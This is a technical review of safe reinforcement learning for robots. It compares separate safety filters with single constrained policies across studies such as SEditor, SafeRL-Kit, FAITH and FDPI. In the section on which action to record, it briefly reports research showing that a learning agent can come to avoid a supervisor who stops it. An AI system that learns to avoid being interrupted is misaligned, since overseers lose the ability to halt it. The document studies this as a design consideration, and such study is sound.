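Some students also lacked information that the switching rule uses. The predictors in VAPS read the last 20 observations, and VAPS tracks which policy is in control. A student that receives only the current observation lacks the earlier observations and the record of which policy is in control, and adding units would not supply them. If two histories lead to the same observation but call for different actions, the student must respond to both in the same way. Suppose the teacher outputs 1 after one history and −1 after the other, equally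 often. A student trained to minimise its squared error would output 0, which might suit neither situation.

A recurrent student can avoid this problem in principle, but memory alone made little difference. The basic recurrent student had slightly more head contact than the basic student without memory. DAgger helped the single-observation student most but did not help the recurrent one, because the added recordings began at the alarm and left out the earlier steps it needed to build up its memory. So no student had both a recurrent memory and DAgger data with the full history.

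The end-to-end comparison is also unequal in how the policies were trained. The end-to-end policy's reward included the protective-fall terms but no terms for landing on its feet after abandoning the flip. Ju and colleagues left these out because the two backup objectives conflict, but VAPS benefits from both. The backup policies also trained from a collection of difficult mid-flight and landing moments, whereas the end-to-end policy learned about failure from episodes in which it lost control of the flip. The end-to-end policy's penalty had a fixed weight, so the comparison is weak evidence about single-policy methods such as CPO or PID Lagrangian control, which adjust to a cost limit.

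The split has a practical advantage however well a larger network might do. When engineers change the nominal policy, they need to retrain only the predictor that monitors it. Ju and colleagues tested this on 16 versions of a new nominal policy, saved at different stages of training. VAPS protected the head throughout without reducing the number of flips each version completed.

### Unequal comparisons

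A decomposed design can also appear better because the experiment favours it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published results for safe reinforcement learning using the original code. They found three faults that made the problem easier for the safe method:

- The safe agents started from a narrower range of conditions, so they had less to learn.
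- The ordinary agents had to continue after failures that would end a real trial, such as a crash. They therefore had to learn what to do after a crash as well as how to do the task.
- The researchers tuned the settings of their own method but left the ordinary method at its defaults.

When Hamilton and colleagues corrected these faults, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They also criticise papers that report only one random seed, because researchers can then choose a favourable run, and they recommend at least five. Their criticism concerns comparisons of safe methods with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the same faults could affect comparisons of one policy with two.

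SEditor's experiment largely avoids the first two faults, since it tested all methods on the same randomly generated tasks under the same rules. The third is harder to rule out. Yu and colleagues used the same settings for SEditor and the doubled policy wherever they could, but settings that suit SEditor may not suit a single policy. They report trying different learning rates only for two other baselines, PPO with a multiplier and a related method called FOCOPS. The navigation results also come from three seeds, fewer than Hamilton and colleagues recommend.

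*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite of SEditor's result in a driving benchmark. It compared two methods with a separate safety component to three single-policy methods, using five seeds and giving every network two hidden layers of 256 units. In the SpeedLimit task, a car earns reward for driving along a road but incurs a cost at every step above 1.5 metres per second. In MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator, a car must follow a route through heavy traffic without crashing or leaving the road.

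| Method | Design | SpeedLimit: return, cost per episode | MetaDrive: success, cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | Separate safety component | 652, 76 | 73%, 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | Separate safety component | 624, 187 | 78%, 14.2 |
| TD3 with a multiplier | Single policy | 566, 7.3 | 74%, 9.2 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | Single policy | 632, 7.8 | 68%, 3.3 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | Single policy | 685, 5.4 | 73%, 4.3 |

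Zhang and colleagues built all five methods on TD3, which, like SAC, reuses recorded experience. Safety Layer replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that a linear model predicts will be safe at the next step. Feasible Actor-Critic trains a network to choose a different multiplier for each state. Exact Penalty Optimization, their own method, applies a large fixed penalty to any predicted cost above the limit.

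The single-policy methods had lower costs on both tasks, and on SpeedLimit the decomposed methods' costs were more than nine times as high. Zhang and colleagues put the two decomposed methods' violations on SpeedLimit at around 10% of steps, but their results list rates of 33% and 43%. Recovery RL had a second policy network as large as the first, while the single-policy methods had only one, so extra parameters do not guarantee a better result.

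This comparison is also uneven, because it removed the pretraining on recorded violations that Recovery RL depends on. In SafeRL-Kit, the safety critic starts with no data and has only the first fifth of training to learn before the recovery policy can take over. SafeRL-Kit also uses a much higher cost discount, 0.99, and a risk threshold of 0.1. With an accurate critic, those settings would trigger the recovery policy up to 229 steps before a violation that was certain to happen, compared with five steps in the original paper's navigation task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in the critic's risk estimates caused most of Recovery RL's trouble. The benchmark did not include SEditor, so it does not directly contradict SEditor's result.

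SafeRL-Kit suggests another reason why SEditor's single-policy competitor may have done badly. It found that methods with a multiplier were very sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, and that a high rate could reduce performance dramatically. It recommends a rate far below the policy's, and used one 30 times lower. In SEditor's experiment, the multiplier's rate was about 30 times higher than the policy's, for both SEditor and the doubled policy. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because SafeRL-Kit updates the multiplier from predicted future cost and SEditor updates it from the violation rate per step, which is usually a much smaller number. But a fast multiplier may well harm a single policy more than SEditor, because every change in λ alters a single policy's whole objective, whereas SEditor's task policy has no λ in its objective and can continue learning the task.

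### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary the size of the networks and the way they learn independently. It could use the two racing tasks and the two Push 2 tasks, where SEditor's lead was largest, and compare four arrangements:

1. A single policy with a multiplier, at the normal size and at two, four and eight times that size.
2. SEditor, with its two policy networks together matching each of those sizes.
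3. SEditor's two networks, connected in the same way but both trained to maximise the single-policy objective, Q(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a).
4. Single networks of each size, trained to imitate a finished SEditor.

The third arrangement tests whether the separate objectives matter or only the way the networks are connected. Yu and colleagues present its joint objective as a step towards SEditor's two separate ones, but they do not report an experiment with it. The fourth arrangement trains a single network by imitation, so it tests what the network can represent without requiring it to discover the behaviour by trial and error.

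Each arrangement would need its own tuning of the multiplier's learning rate and the amount of random exploration, using the same number of trials. The single policy should also have access to a distribution with several peaks, so that it can steer to either side of an obstacle. Training would have to continue until the results stopped improving, with at least ten seeds. The researchers should report success and violation rates separately as well as any combined score, so that a weak unconstrained baseline cannot exaggerate the differences.

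If the single policy improved with size until it matched SEditor at the same total size, capacity would explain the original result. If it stopped improving before it matched SEditor, but a network of the same size could imitate SEditor, the difficulty would be in learning the behaviour. If small networks failed to imitate SEditor and larger ones succeeded, the small ones probably could not represent the behaviour. If the jointly trained networks matched SEditor, designers could get the benefit by having one network propose an action and another correct it, without giving them different aims.

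## Training the task policy alongside the safety component

A designer who uses two components has to decide when to combine them. The simplest plan is to train the task policy alone and add the safety component at the end. The designer can then use an existing policy, but that policy was trained without corrections and may respond badly to them. The alternative is to train the task policy with the safety component in place. The designer must then choose what to record when the safety component changes an action, and whether to penalise the task policy for the change.

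The separation theorem supports training the task policy with the filter in place, but it does not show how much a designer loses by adding a learned filter after training.

### How FAITH learns its filter

FAITH, a system by Zhang and colleagues, trains four main networks: a safety critic, a backup actor, a safety filter and a task policy. It needs no model of the robot's dynamics. The designer supplies only a harm function h(s), which is negative in safe states, positive in unsafe ones, and larger for worse violations. For the robot whose position p must stay between −1 and 1, h is |p| − 1.

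The safety critic, Q_h(s, a), estimates the peak harm, meaning the largest value h will ever reach if the robot takes action a and then does its best to stay safe. Leaving aside a discount factor, its update pulls Q_h(s, a) towards

max(h(s), Q_h(s′, b(s′)))

where b is the backup actor, a policy trained to choose the action with the lowest predicted harm. Because the backup actor learns to brake, the critic can avoid the earlier mistake of treating a state as hopeless when the robot could still stop. In the braking example, the correct peak harm is −0.18 from (0.5, 0.8) and 0.02 from (0.7, 0.8).

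The filter is a network that adds a correction to the proposed action â, as SEditor's editor does. It learns to choose an executed action a that minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ·max(0, Q_h(s, a) + δ)

where δ is a safety margin and λ grows during training up to a fixed maximum. Suppose the task policy proposes 0.9, only actions up to 0.5 are safe, and the term inside the maximum equals a − 0.5. With λ at 0.2, the best output is 0.8, which is still unsafe. The output reaches 0.5 when λ reaches 0.8, and it stays there however much further λ rises. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum λ to a quarter of its usual value, the robot between two limits committed a violation in nearly every episode.

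The same formula works when no safe action exists. Suppose an action a between −1 and 1 has a predicted harm of 0.3 + 0.1a, so that even full braking (a = −1) has a predicted harm of 0.2. With λ at 10, the filter changes a proposal of 0.9 to 0.4, and with λ at 38 or more it brakes fully. FAITH therefore needs no rule for detecting hopeless states and no separate recovery policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal filter comes within D²/λ of the lowest predicted harm, where D is the largest possible distance between two actions, but the prediction can be wrong.

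The task policy trains with PPO on the task reward alone. Each update credits the proposed action with the reward that followed the executed one, and the filter stays fixed during the update. The other three networks learn from a large store of past experience, which keeps old violations and near misses available after the task policy has stopped producing them. In some episodes, the backup actor takes control part of the time so the critic also learns what cautious actions lead to. Without those episodes, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to an average of 84% for the robot between two limits, with large differences between seeds.

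Unlike SEditor's editor, this filter accounts only for the size of a change, not the utility lost. The task policy therefore has to learn how to do the task well near the boundary, which makes its training more important.

### The value of training through the filter

Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the filter from the task policy's training environment. They also froze a finished filter and trained a new task policy through it. They ran the tests on Car-Circle, which is Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task with the Car robot, and on the robot between two limits.

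| Training arrangement | Robot between limits: return, safe episodes | Car-Circle: return, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy and filter trained together | −220.64, 100% | 19.20, 100% |
| New task policy trained through the frozen filter | −221.09, 99.98% | 18.46, 100% |
| Task policy trained without the filter in its environment | −230.45, 97.5% | 8.96, 98.4% |

On Car-Circle, the return fell by more than half. It fell by only about 4% for the robot between two limits, probably because that task leaves little to adapt. If a policy simply accelerates towards the reward, the filter stops it near the boundary, which is close to the best position. A car circling at speed, however, has to take a different path when the filter keeps it away from the walls.

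The Car-Circle figure has a wide margin of error. It averages three seeds with a standard deviation of 5.21, and for each seed Zhang and colleagues chose the safest of three late checkpoints. The ablation also changes more than the task policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy trained without the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the stored experience and make a good filter harder to learn. To isolate the value of adaptation, they would have needed to pair the finished filter with a policy trained on its own.

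On these tasks, training a new policy with the filter frozen worked nearly as well as joint training, and it avoids the problem of two components changing together. However, the new policy learned the same task that the filter was trained on. A different task could take the robot to states that were rare in the filter's training.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the filter network with a search. The search kept any proposal that the critic accepted, and otherwise sampled 1,025 actions and took the acceptable one nearest to the proposal. The search was 18 times slower than the network, and the share of safe episodes on Car-Circle dropped to 96.9%.

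### A humanoid that falls away from people

The larger test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. In one task it followed walking commands, and in the other it was also pushed at the start of each episode. A fall counted as a violation only if the robot entered the region.

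For comparison, Zhang and colleagues added a conventional filter to an ordinary walking policy without retraining the policy. The filter was the simplified kind described earlier, which limits approach speed to a fixed multiple of the distance, so with a multiple of 0 the robot is not allowed to approach at all. The last column of the table gives the deepest intrusion into the region, averaged over only the pushed episodes in which every method failed.

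| Method | Walking: safe episodes, return | Pushed: safe episodes, return | Deepest intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37%, 2,428 | 21.53%, 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Conventional filter, multiple of 0 | 99.95%, 2,094 | 84.52%, 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Conventional filter, multiple of 1 | 99.71%, 2,362 | 78.56%, 117.1 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 99.95%, 2,365 | 85.45%, 80.0 | 0.153 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return while walking, with about two unsafe episodes in 4,096. The conventional filter with a multiple of 1 had almost the same return, with about twelve unsafe episodes. Adding a filter to an existing policy therefore reduced the return very little here, unlike in Car-Circle. One likely reason is that the conventional filter changes the velocity command, and the walking policy had already learned to follow many different commands. A corrected command is therefore similar to what the policy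 was trained on, which would not be true of a correction to the joint targets.

After a push, FAITH led in safety by less than one percentage point, and its return was 31% below that of the safest conventional filter. It had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the region. The reward for staying upright and walking did not prevent this, because the filter ranks safety above task reward, however large the loss. In the episodes where all methods failed, FAITH intruded least on average, but its lead was smaller than the spread between episodes. Its clearest success in states where failure was unavoidable was on the robot between two limits, where it matched the lowest achievable peak harm to four decimal places.

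The humanoid's reward penalised contact forces, most heavily on the head and hands, so the task policy's objective still included protecting the robot, while the filter was responsible for protecting people. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a physical G1, with boxes in place of a person. The robot kept its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one, but they report no safety statistics for these trials.

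### Action aliasing

Training through a filter can hide differences between unsafe actions from the learner, a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose that only actions up to 0.5 are safe and the filter replaces anything higher with 0.5. Proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 then both become 0.5 and lead to the same reward and next state, so the learner gets no signal that 0.6 was closer to being safe.

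It does no harm if 0.5 is the best safe action, because every proposal above 0.5 then gives the best result. It is a problem when the best action is lower, say 0.3. A policy that proposes 0.9 has to lower its proposal by 0.4 before the result starts to change, and nothing in its experience indicates that it should.

Randomness in the policy's proposals can help. If they vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of them fall below 0.5, and the learner finds out that lower actions earn more. If they vary around 0.9 with the same standard deviation, fewer than one in 30,000 falls below 0.5.

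When an action has several components, a filter that picks the nearest safe action hides only some of the information. Suppose the filter caps a car's throttle at 0.5 but leaves its steering alone. The policy still learns how to steer, since different steering proposals have different results. It loses information only in the direction the filter pushes. At a corner of the safe set, where several limits apply at once, the filter can hide information in every direction. The analysis by Markgraf and colleagues assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, with no unsafe gap in the middle, so it excludes cases like the earlier steering example, in which the robot could safely pass on either side of an obstacle.

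### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train with such a filter. In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The critic learns the value of each proposed action, and the learning algorithm can learn about the filter only from the results. FAITH works this way. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic learns the value of executed actions, and the gradient passes back through the filter to the network that proposed the action.

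The best achievable return is the same either way, but learning can differ. In the second arrangement, the policy's update contains the product

(slope of the value at the executed action) × (slope of the filter) × (slope of the policy)

Suppose the value falls by 4 per unit of action at 0.5, so the policy should propose a smaller action. For any proposal above 0.5, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action, so the filter's slope is 0. Multiplying the value's slope of −4 by the filter's slope gives exactly 0, so the policy does not change, however good the critic is.

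In the first arrangement, a perfect critic would be just as unhelpful, because it would assign the same value to every proposal above 0.5. A real critic is a neural network that only approximates those values and tends to smooth out the corner at 0.5. This can leave a slight slope that leads the policy back towards the safe actions, so an imperfect critic may train a better policy than a perfect one would.

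Some common algorithms, such as A2C, use a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only the value of each state. For these algorithms, it makes no difference to training whether the designer treats the safety component as part of the policy or part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements make identical updates at every step, because the update depends on the probability of the proposed action, the rewards received and the state values, which are the same in both.

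### Three remedies for aliasing

When the filter belongs to the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared size of the correction:

w‖a − â‖²

With a weight w of 1, the penalty is 0.01 for a proposal of 0.6 and 0.16 for a proposal of 0.9, so the training signal indicates which proposal is closer to safe.

In principle, this penalty leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A policy that proposes 0.9 and gets 0.5 could propose 0.5 directly, which would execute the same action and avoid the penalty. But a policy that explores at random can't keep its proposals exactly at the boundary. If they centre on 0.5, the filter corrects half of them, and the penalty pushes the policy away from the boundary. This hurts performance when the best actions are near the boundary, as they often are for a robot taking the shortest path past an obstacle.

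If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not fix the zero slope. Earlier researchers instead added the size of the correction to the policy's training loss. This moves an unsafe proposal towards the boundary, but it does not account for later corrections and cannot move the proposal further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second critic that predicts the total future penalty from each proposal. Its gradient reaches the proposal without passing through the filter.

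The experiments tested the arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns for TD3, whose policy always proposes the same action in a given state. Higher (less negative) returns are better. For each remedy, the table shows the return with the best of four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2.

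| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With correction loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three tasks, and several of those training runs failed to converge, which fits the gradient analysis. With a remedy, it matched or beat the other arrangement on every task, although the quadrotor result was slightly lower on average. Training also took about 4 to 12 times as long, because each update requires differentiating through an optimisation problem. The comparison favours all the remedies, because their results use the best of four weights, chosen after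 the fact, while the plain versions had only one attempt.

The reward penalty is popular, but it did not help reliably. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut corrections per episode from 194 to 46 and raised the return. On the building task, a weight of 1 eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, every weight lowered the return. With A2C on the obstacle task, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and led the filter to correct the robot at every step, even though the penalty was meant to reduce corrections. Using a penalty therefore brings back the tuning problem that separate components were supposed to avoid.

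### Which action to record

The remedies above keep the task policy's proposed action in the training data. A designer could instead record the action the robot executed, which may seem more accurate. The choice affects which actions the task policy learns to propose.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the standard decision problem so that the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. They then analysed in theory how common algorithms behave after long training. Some ignore the modifications completely, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid modifications that lower their reward.

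For example, suppose a robot can take a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor is worth 10, but half the time a supervisor stops the robot there and it earns nothing. The long corridor is always worth 7. If Q-learning records the executed actions, it learns that driving on in the short corridor is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. It then values the short corridor at 10, as if the robot could always drive on, and the robot keeps going there. If Q-learning records the proposed actions instead, it learns that *trying* to drive on is worth 5, so the robot takes the long corridor to avoid the supervisor.

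The better choice depends on the safety component's purpose. If it is a fixed filter that prevents collisions, the designer wants the policy to account for it when planning. If it is a person who may need to stop the robot, the designer may prefer a policy that doesn't learn to avoid being stopped.

If a filter always blocks an unsafe action, recording executed actions also means the policy may keep proposing that action, a problem that Recovery RL's relabelling avoids.

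### Dependence on the filter

A policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues studied this by training 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each combination of settings. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft approached its target.

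The filters differed in how they detected danger and how they responded. An explicit filter detects danger using a safe set written by an engineer, while an implicit one simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over. A simplex filter responds by switching to the backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. The docking task used all four combinations, while the pendulum task used only the implicit simplex filter.

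Hamilton and colleagues compared five training configurations:

- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, but a penalty for violations
- a filter and no penalty
- a filter, with a penalty each time it intervened
- a filter, with the executed action recorded in place of the proposal

They then tested the finished policies with and without the filter. The table gives docking success rates for PPO with simplex filters.

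| Task and filter | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, implicit | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, implicit | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, implicit | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, implicit | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking, explicit | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking, explicit | Yes | 88% | 89% |

In two dimensions with the implicit filter, policies trained without a penalty lost most of their success rate when the filter was removed. A penalty reduced this drop but did not prevent it. How much a policy depended on the filter also varied with the random seed, so one successful test without the filter gives little assurance that a policy from another training run would succeed without it.

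A policy can also depend on the filter even if its success rate barely changes without it. Hamilton and colleagues found this when they removed the explicit filter from policies trained with it but without a penalty. The policies could still dock, but they broke the speed limit on about 155 steps of a 230-step episode. Policies trained with both the filter and the penalty broke it on 1.2 steps. A policy that has never been penalized for speeding has no incentive to slow down on its own.

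Recording the executed action was the worst choice for PPO. On the pendulum, policies trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the filter, which intervened about 28 times per episode, but only 65 steps on average without it. In two-dimensional docking with the explicit simplex filter, they never succeeded. This is probably because PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy, and the filter chose some of the recorded actions. SAC can also learn from actions its own policy didn't choose, and it did equally well on the pendulum whichever action was recorded.

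Hamilton and colleagues found that the explicit simplex filter produced the most consistent policies. They suggest that it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more room to explore. They also conclude that PPO benefits more from a filter than SAC does. The docking evidence for that comparison is weak because the rewards had been designed for PPO and SAC rarely succeeded under any configuration.

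They ranked a single-policy design highest overall, with no filter and a penalty for violations. But they compared configurations by their performance without a filter, so the ranking applies to a designer who plans to remove the filter after training. For a designer who also needs safety during training, they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions.

### Shields that the finished policy rarely needs

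Training with a filter can also improve a policy that hardly ever triggers the filter afterwards. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both a control action and how long to hold it before observing the system again. Longer intervals save computation and communication, but they are risky for an unstable system such as an upright pendulum. The filter was a shield that predicted the next state and, if that state looked unsafe, switched to a standard stabilising controller at the shortest interval. The agent lost 100 points for each override.

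Removing the shield made the average interval 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter and left the systems further from their targets, even though an override forces the shortest interval. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the finished policy triggered the shield only 0.04% of the time. The benefit therefore probably came from training, where a shield lets the agent try long intervals without ending the episode in a crash.

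With SAC, the trained policies never triggered the shield on any of the three main tasks. A heavy penalty can therefore teach a policy to avoid triggering its shield, at least in systems that only need to stay near a known equilibrium.

PPO, however, failed under the same arrangement. On the pendulum, it either stuck to very short intervals or kept triggering the shield. Its best average interval was 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for an algorithm that reuses old data. Haroon and colleagues think that rare, large penalties are easier to learn from when the algorithm can replay them. Hamilton and colleagues used much smaller penalties (1 point on the pendulum and 0.001 in docking), which may explain why PPO did well in their tests. They left the effect of penalty size to future work.

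### Matching the training to the deployment

If the filter will always run on the finished robot, the task policy should train with the filter active. The designer should record the actions the policy proposes and start without a penalty for corrections. The Car-Circle result suggests that training without the filter can hurt performance badly, and the policy's dependence on the filter matters less when the filter is permanent. A designer who already has a good filter can freeze it. If the policy stops improving while the filter corrects almost every action, aliasing is a likely cause, and the easiest remedy to try is a small penalty on the size of the correction. The designer should compare returns as well as interventions, because a penalty can reduce both.

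If the robot will sometimes run without the filter, perhaps because the onboard computer is too slow or the filter covers only the test site, the task policy must be trained with some signal about harm. This signal can be a penalty for interventions if training must be safe, or for violations if training happens in a simulator. Either penalty puts part of the safety objective back into the task policy, so the designer gives up some of the separation to get a policy that can work without the filter. The final tests should be run with the filter off and count violations over many seeds.

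If the task policy can't be retrained, a safety filter does the least damage when it changes an input that the policy was already trained to follow, such as the humanoid's walking command. Correcting individual motors is more likely to put the policy in situations it never learned to handle.

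## When the safety component is wrong

The theorem about perfect filters assumes exact knowledge of which states are safe, but real safety components rely on estimates. A wrong estimate can cause a false alarm, which blocks a safe action and loses reward, or a miss, which lets an unsafe action through. A single policy trained on cost data also relies on estimates, so many of these errors can occur in either design.

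### Looking one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted to train controllers for robots and data-centre cooling without a single violation. They placed a safety layer after the task policy. The layer monitors a measured quantity, such as a temperature or a position, that must stay below a limit C. If c is the present value, the layer predicts the next value as

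c + g(s)·a

where a is the proposed action and g(s) is a neural network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity in state s. If the prediction is within the limit, the layer lets the action through. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the prediction down to the limit:

a* = a − g·(c + g·a − C)/‖g‖²

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball 0.1 by the next step. A proposed velocity of 0.8 would take the ball to 0.93, so the layer reduces the velocity to 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to the limit.

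Dalal and colleagues trained the network g on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. They tested the layer on two tasks in which the policy set a ball's velocity and two in which it fired a spaceship's thrusters. There were no violations on any task with any of the ten random seeds. For comparison, they trained a policy without the layer and penalised it for going near the walls. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation with each width. However, the penalty was fixed, so the comparison does not cover single policies that adjust a multiplier.

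The spaceship result is surprising, because a one-step prediction can fail badly when the robot has momentum. Take the robot that moves towards a wall at position 1 with a maximum braking of 1. Suppose that it coasts at a speed of 0.8 and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Its next position is

p + 0.08 + 0.005a

where a is the acceleration. The layer's formula has no term for the 0.08, which is the distance the robot will travel whatever it does. When the training actions are random, the best fit for g is 0.005, so the layer predicts that a coasting robot will stay where it is. The robot passes through 0.66, 0.74, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.98 and then hits the wall, without a single correction. Full braking would have worked at 0.66 but not at 0.74.

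Adding the missing term would not help much, because the layer would then predict the collision at 0.98, when full braking changes the next position only from 1.06 to 1.055.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that some actions have long-term effects, and deal with inertia by adding a margin to the limit. A margin of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1 was enough in their spaceship simulation, where damping also slowed the ship. But a fixed margin suits only one speed. In the braking example, where the layer reacts only after the robot has entered the margin, the margin must be 0.40 at a speed of 0.8 but only 0.12 at a speed of 0.4. A margin wide enough for the highest speed keeps a slow robot needlessly far from the wall.

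Control engineers describe this problem using relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate a quantity before the control input appears. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) gives a car's speed limit a relative degree of 1 and its distance to the car ahead a relative degree of 2. Braking changes the speed directly, but it changes the distance only through the speed. In the emergency-braking example in *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021), the distance at the next step does not depend on the current action, so a one-step constraint has no effect on what the car does. The paper instead constrains a later step, which the action can influence.

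If the dynamics are known, the engineer can instead add the stopping distance to the constraint, as *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) recommends. For the robot and the wall, this gives the earlier condition p + v²/2 ≤ 1. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) points out that zero action does not stop a robot that has momentum, so it cannot replace this calculation.

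If the dynamics are unknown, a safety critic can estimate the long-term risk of an action. Yu and colleagues emphasise that SEditor's critic, unlike the safety layer's one-step model, estimates all future cost, so the editor can learn to act long before the robot reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, combine such a critic with both designs. They train the policy on reward and cost together, then correct its actions at run time. The correction takes up to 20 steps in the direction that most reduces predicted cost, and stops once that cost is within the limit. Each step changes each part of the action by at most 0.05, so no part can change by more than 1 in total. If the policy proposed an acceleration of 0.8, the correction could reduce it only to −0.2, well short of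 full braking. The policy must therefore learn to propose actions that are nearly safe.

Both a single policy trained on future costs and a safety component with a long-horizon critic can learn to brake in time. The problem comes from the one-step model, and a single policy has it too if its only safety signal is a one-step prediction. A one-step test can still work better as a filter than as a penalty. Haroon and colleagues replaced their shield with a multiplier that penalised failures of the same one-step test. On a simulated quadrotor, the best saved policies then had violation rates of up to 35%, and the final ones up to 59%. The shield had prevented such violations by construction, because a stabilising controller took over whenever an action failed the test.

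### Safer policies and scarcer violations

A safety critic needs examples of violations. As a policy becomes safer, its data contain fewer of them, so the critic becomes less accurate and the policy may become unsafe again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

Suppose a critic learns from batches of 256 recorded steps. If 1% of all recorded steps are violations, an average batch contains two or three. If the share falls to 0.1%, about three in four batches contain none.

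Yang and colleagues analyse a critic that estimates

F(s) = E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.97, F is 0.74 if a violation is certain in 10 steps, 0.05 if it is certain in 100 steps, and 0 if it will never happen. Suppose the learner estimates F by averaging γᴺ over K trial runs from the same state. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

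|ln γ|·σ/√K + (ln γ)²·σ²/γ^μ

A safer policy usually takes longer to reach a violation, and the time varies more from run to run. Both changes increase the bound.

The paper illustrates this with a random walk. A walker starts L steps from a forbidden point and moves towards it with probability p, or away from it otherwise. The mean time to reach the point is L/(2p − 1). Yang and colleagues give a variance proportional to L², but the walk consists of L independent stages, so the variance should be proportional to L:

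σ² = 4p(1 − p)L/(2p − 1)³

The corrected formula still supports the conclusion. With L = 10, K = 100 and γ = 0.97, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the mean time from 12.5 steps to 50 and the standard deviation from about 2.7 to 35. The error bound rises from about 2% to over 500%, but it is very loose. The actual average error rises from about 0.6% to 5%.

The general theorem covers only states from which both policies eventually commit a violation, and it concerns the bound rather than the error itself. Its proof changes the policy in one state at a time and assumes that the variance in all other states stays the same. This assumption can fail because paths from other states may pass through the changed one. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the paradox than the theorem is.

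### Using a second policy to find violations

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to cause violations. Once the critic classifies more than 95% of recent states as feasible, the second policy collects half of the new data, with the total amount unchanged. A penalty keeps the two policies similar, so the second one tends to pass through hazards near the main policy's usual path.

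The main policy must not learn as if it had chosen these actions itself. FDPI therefore gives each recorded step an importance weight, based on how likely the main policy was to take the same actions compared with the second policy. If the main policy was half as likely to take each of three successive actions, the weight is 1/8. The weights can shrink almost to zero over longer sequences, which is the other reason to keep the policies similar.

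The main policy learns to increase reward where the critic predicts that F is at most 0.1, and to reduce F elsewhere. With γ = 0.97, a value of 0.1 corresponds to a violation that is certain to occur in about 76 steps.

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and two million steps of training. The table compares FDPI with FDPI without the second policy, and with SAC with a multiplier. Costs are the average number of violating steps per episode over the last tenth of training.

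| Task | FDPI: cost, return | Without second policy | SAC with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 0.09, 25.8 | 0.61, 26.5 | 0.09, 14.7 |
| Point Push | 0.44, 22.7 | 0.78, 19.1 | 2.27, 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 0.00, 2,832 | 0.00, 2,809 | 0.00, 2,784 |
| Walker2d Velocity | 0.00, 2,620 | 0.01, 2,787 | 0.00, 2,681 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 0.01, 5,270 | 0.09, 5,351 | 0.10, 5,213 |

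On Point Goal, the second policy reduced cost by 85% and return by less than 3%. The Point Push result is less certain because FDPI's cost had a standard deviation of 0.67 across seeds. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, cost was already almost zero.

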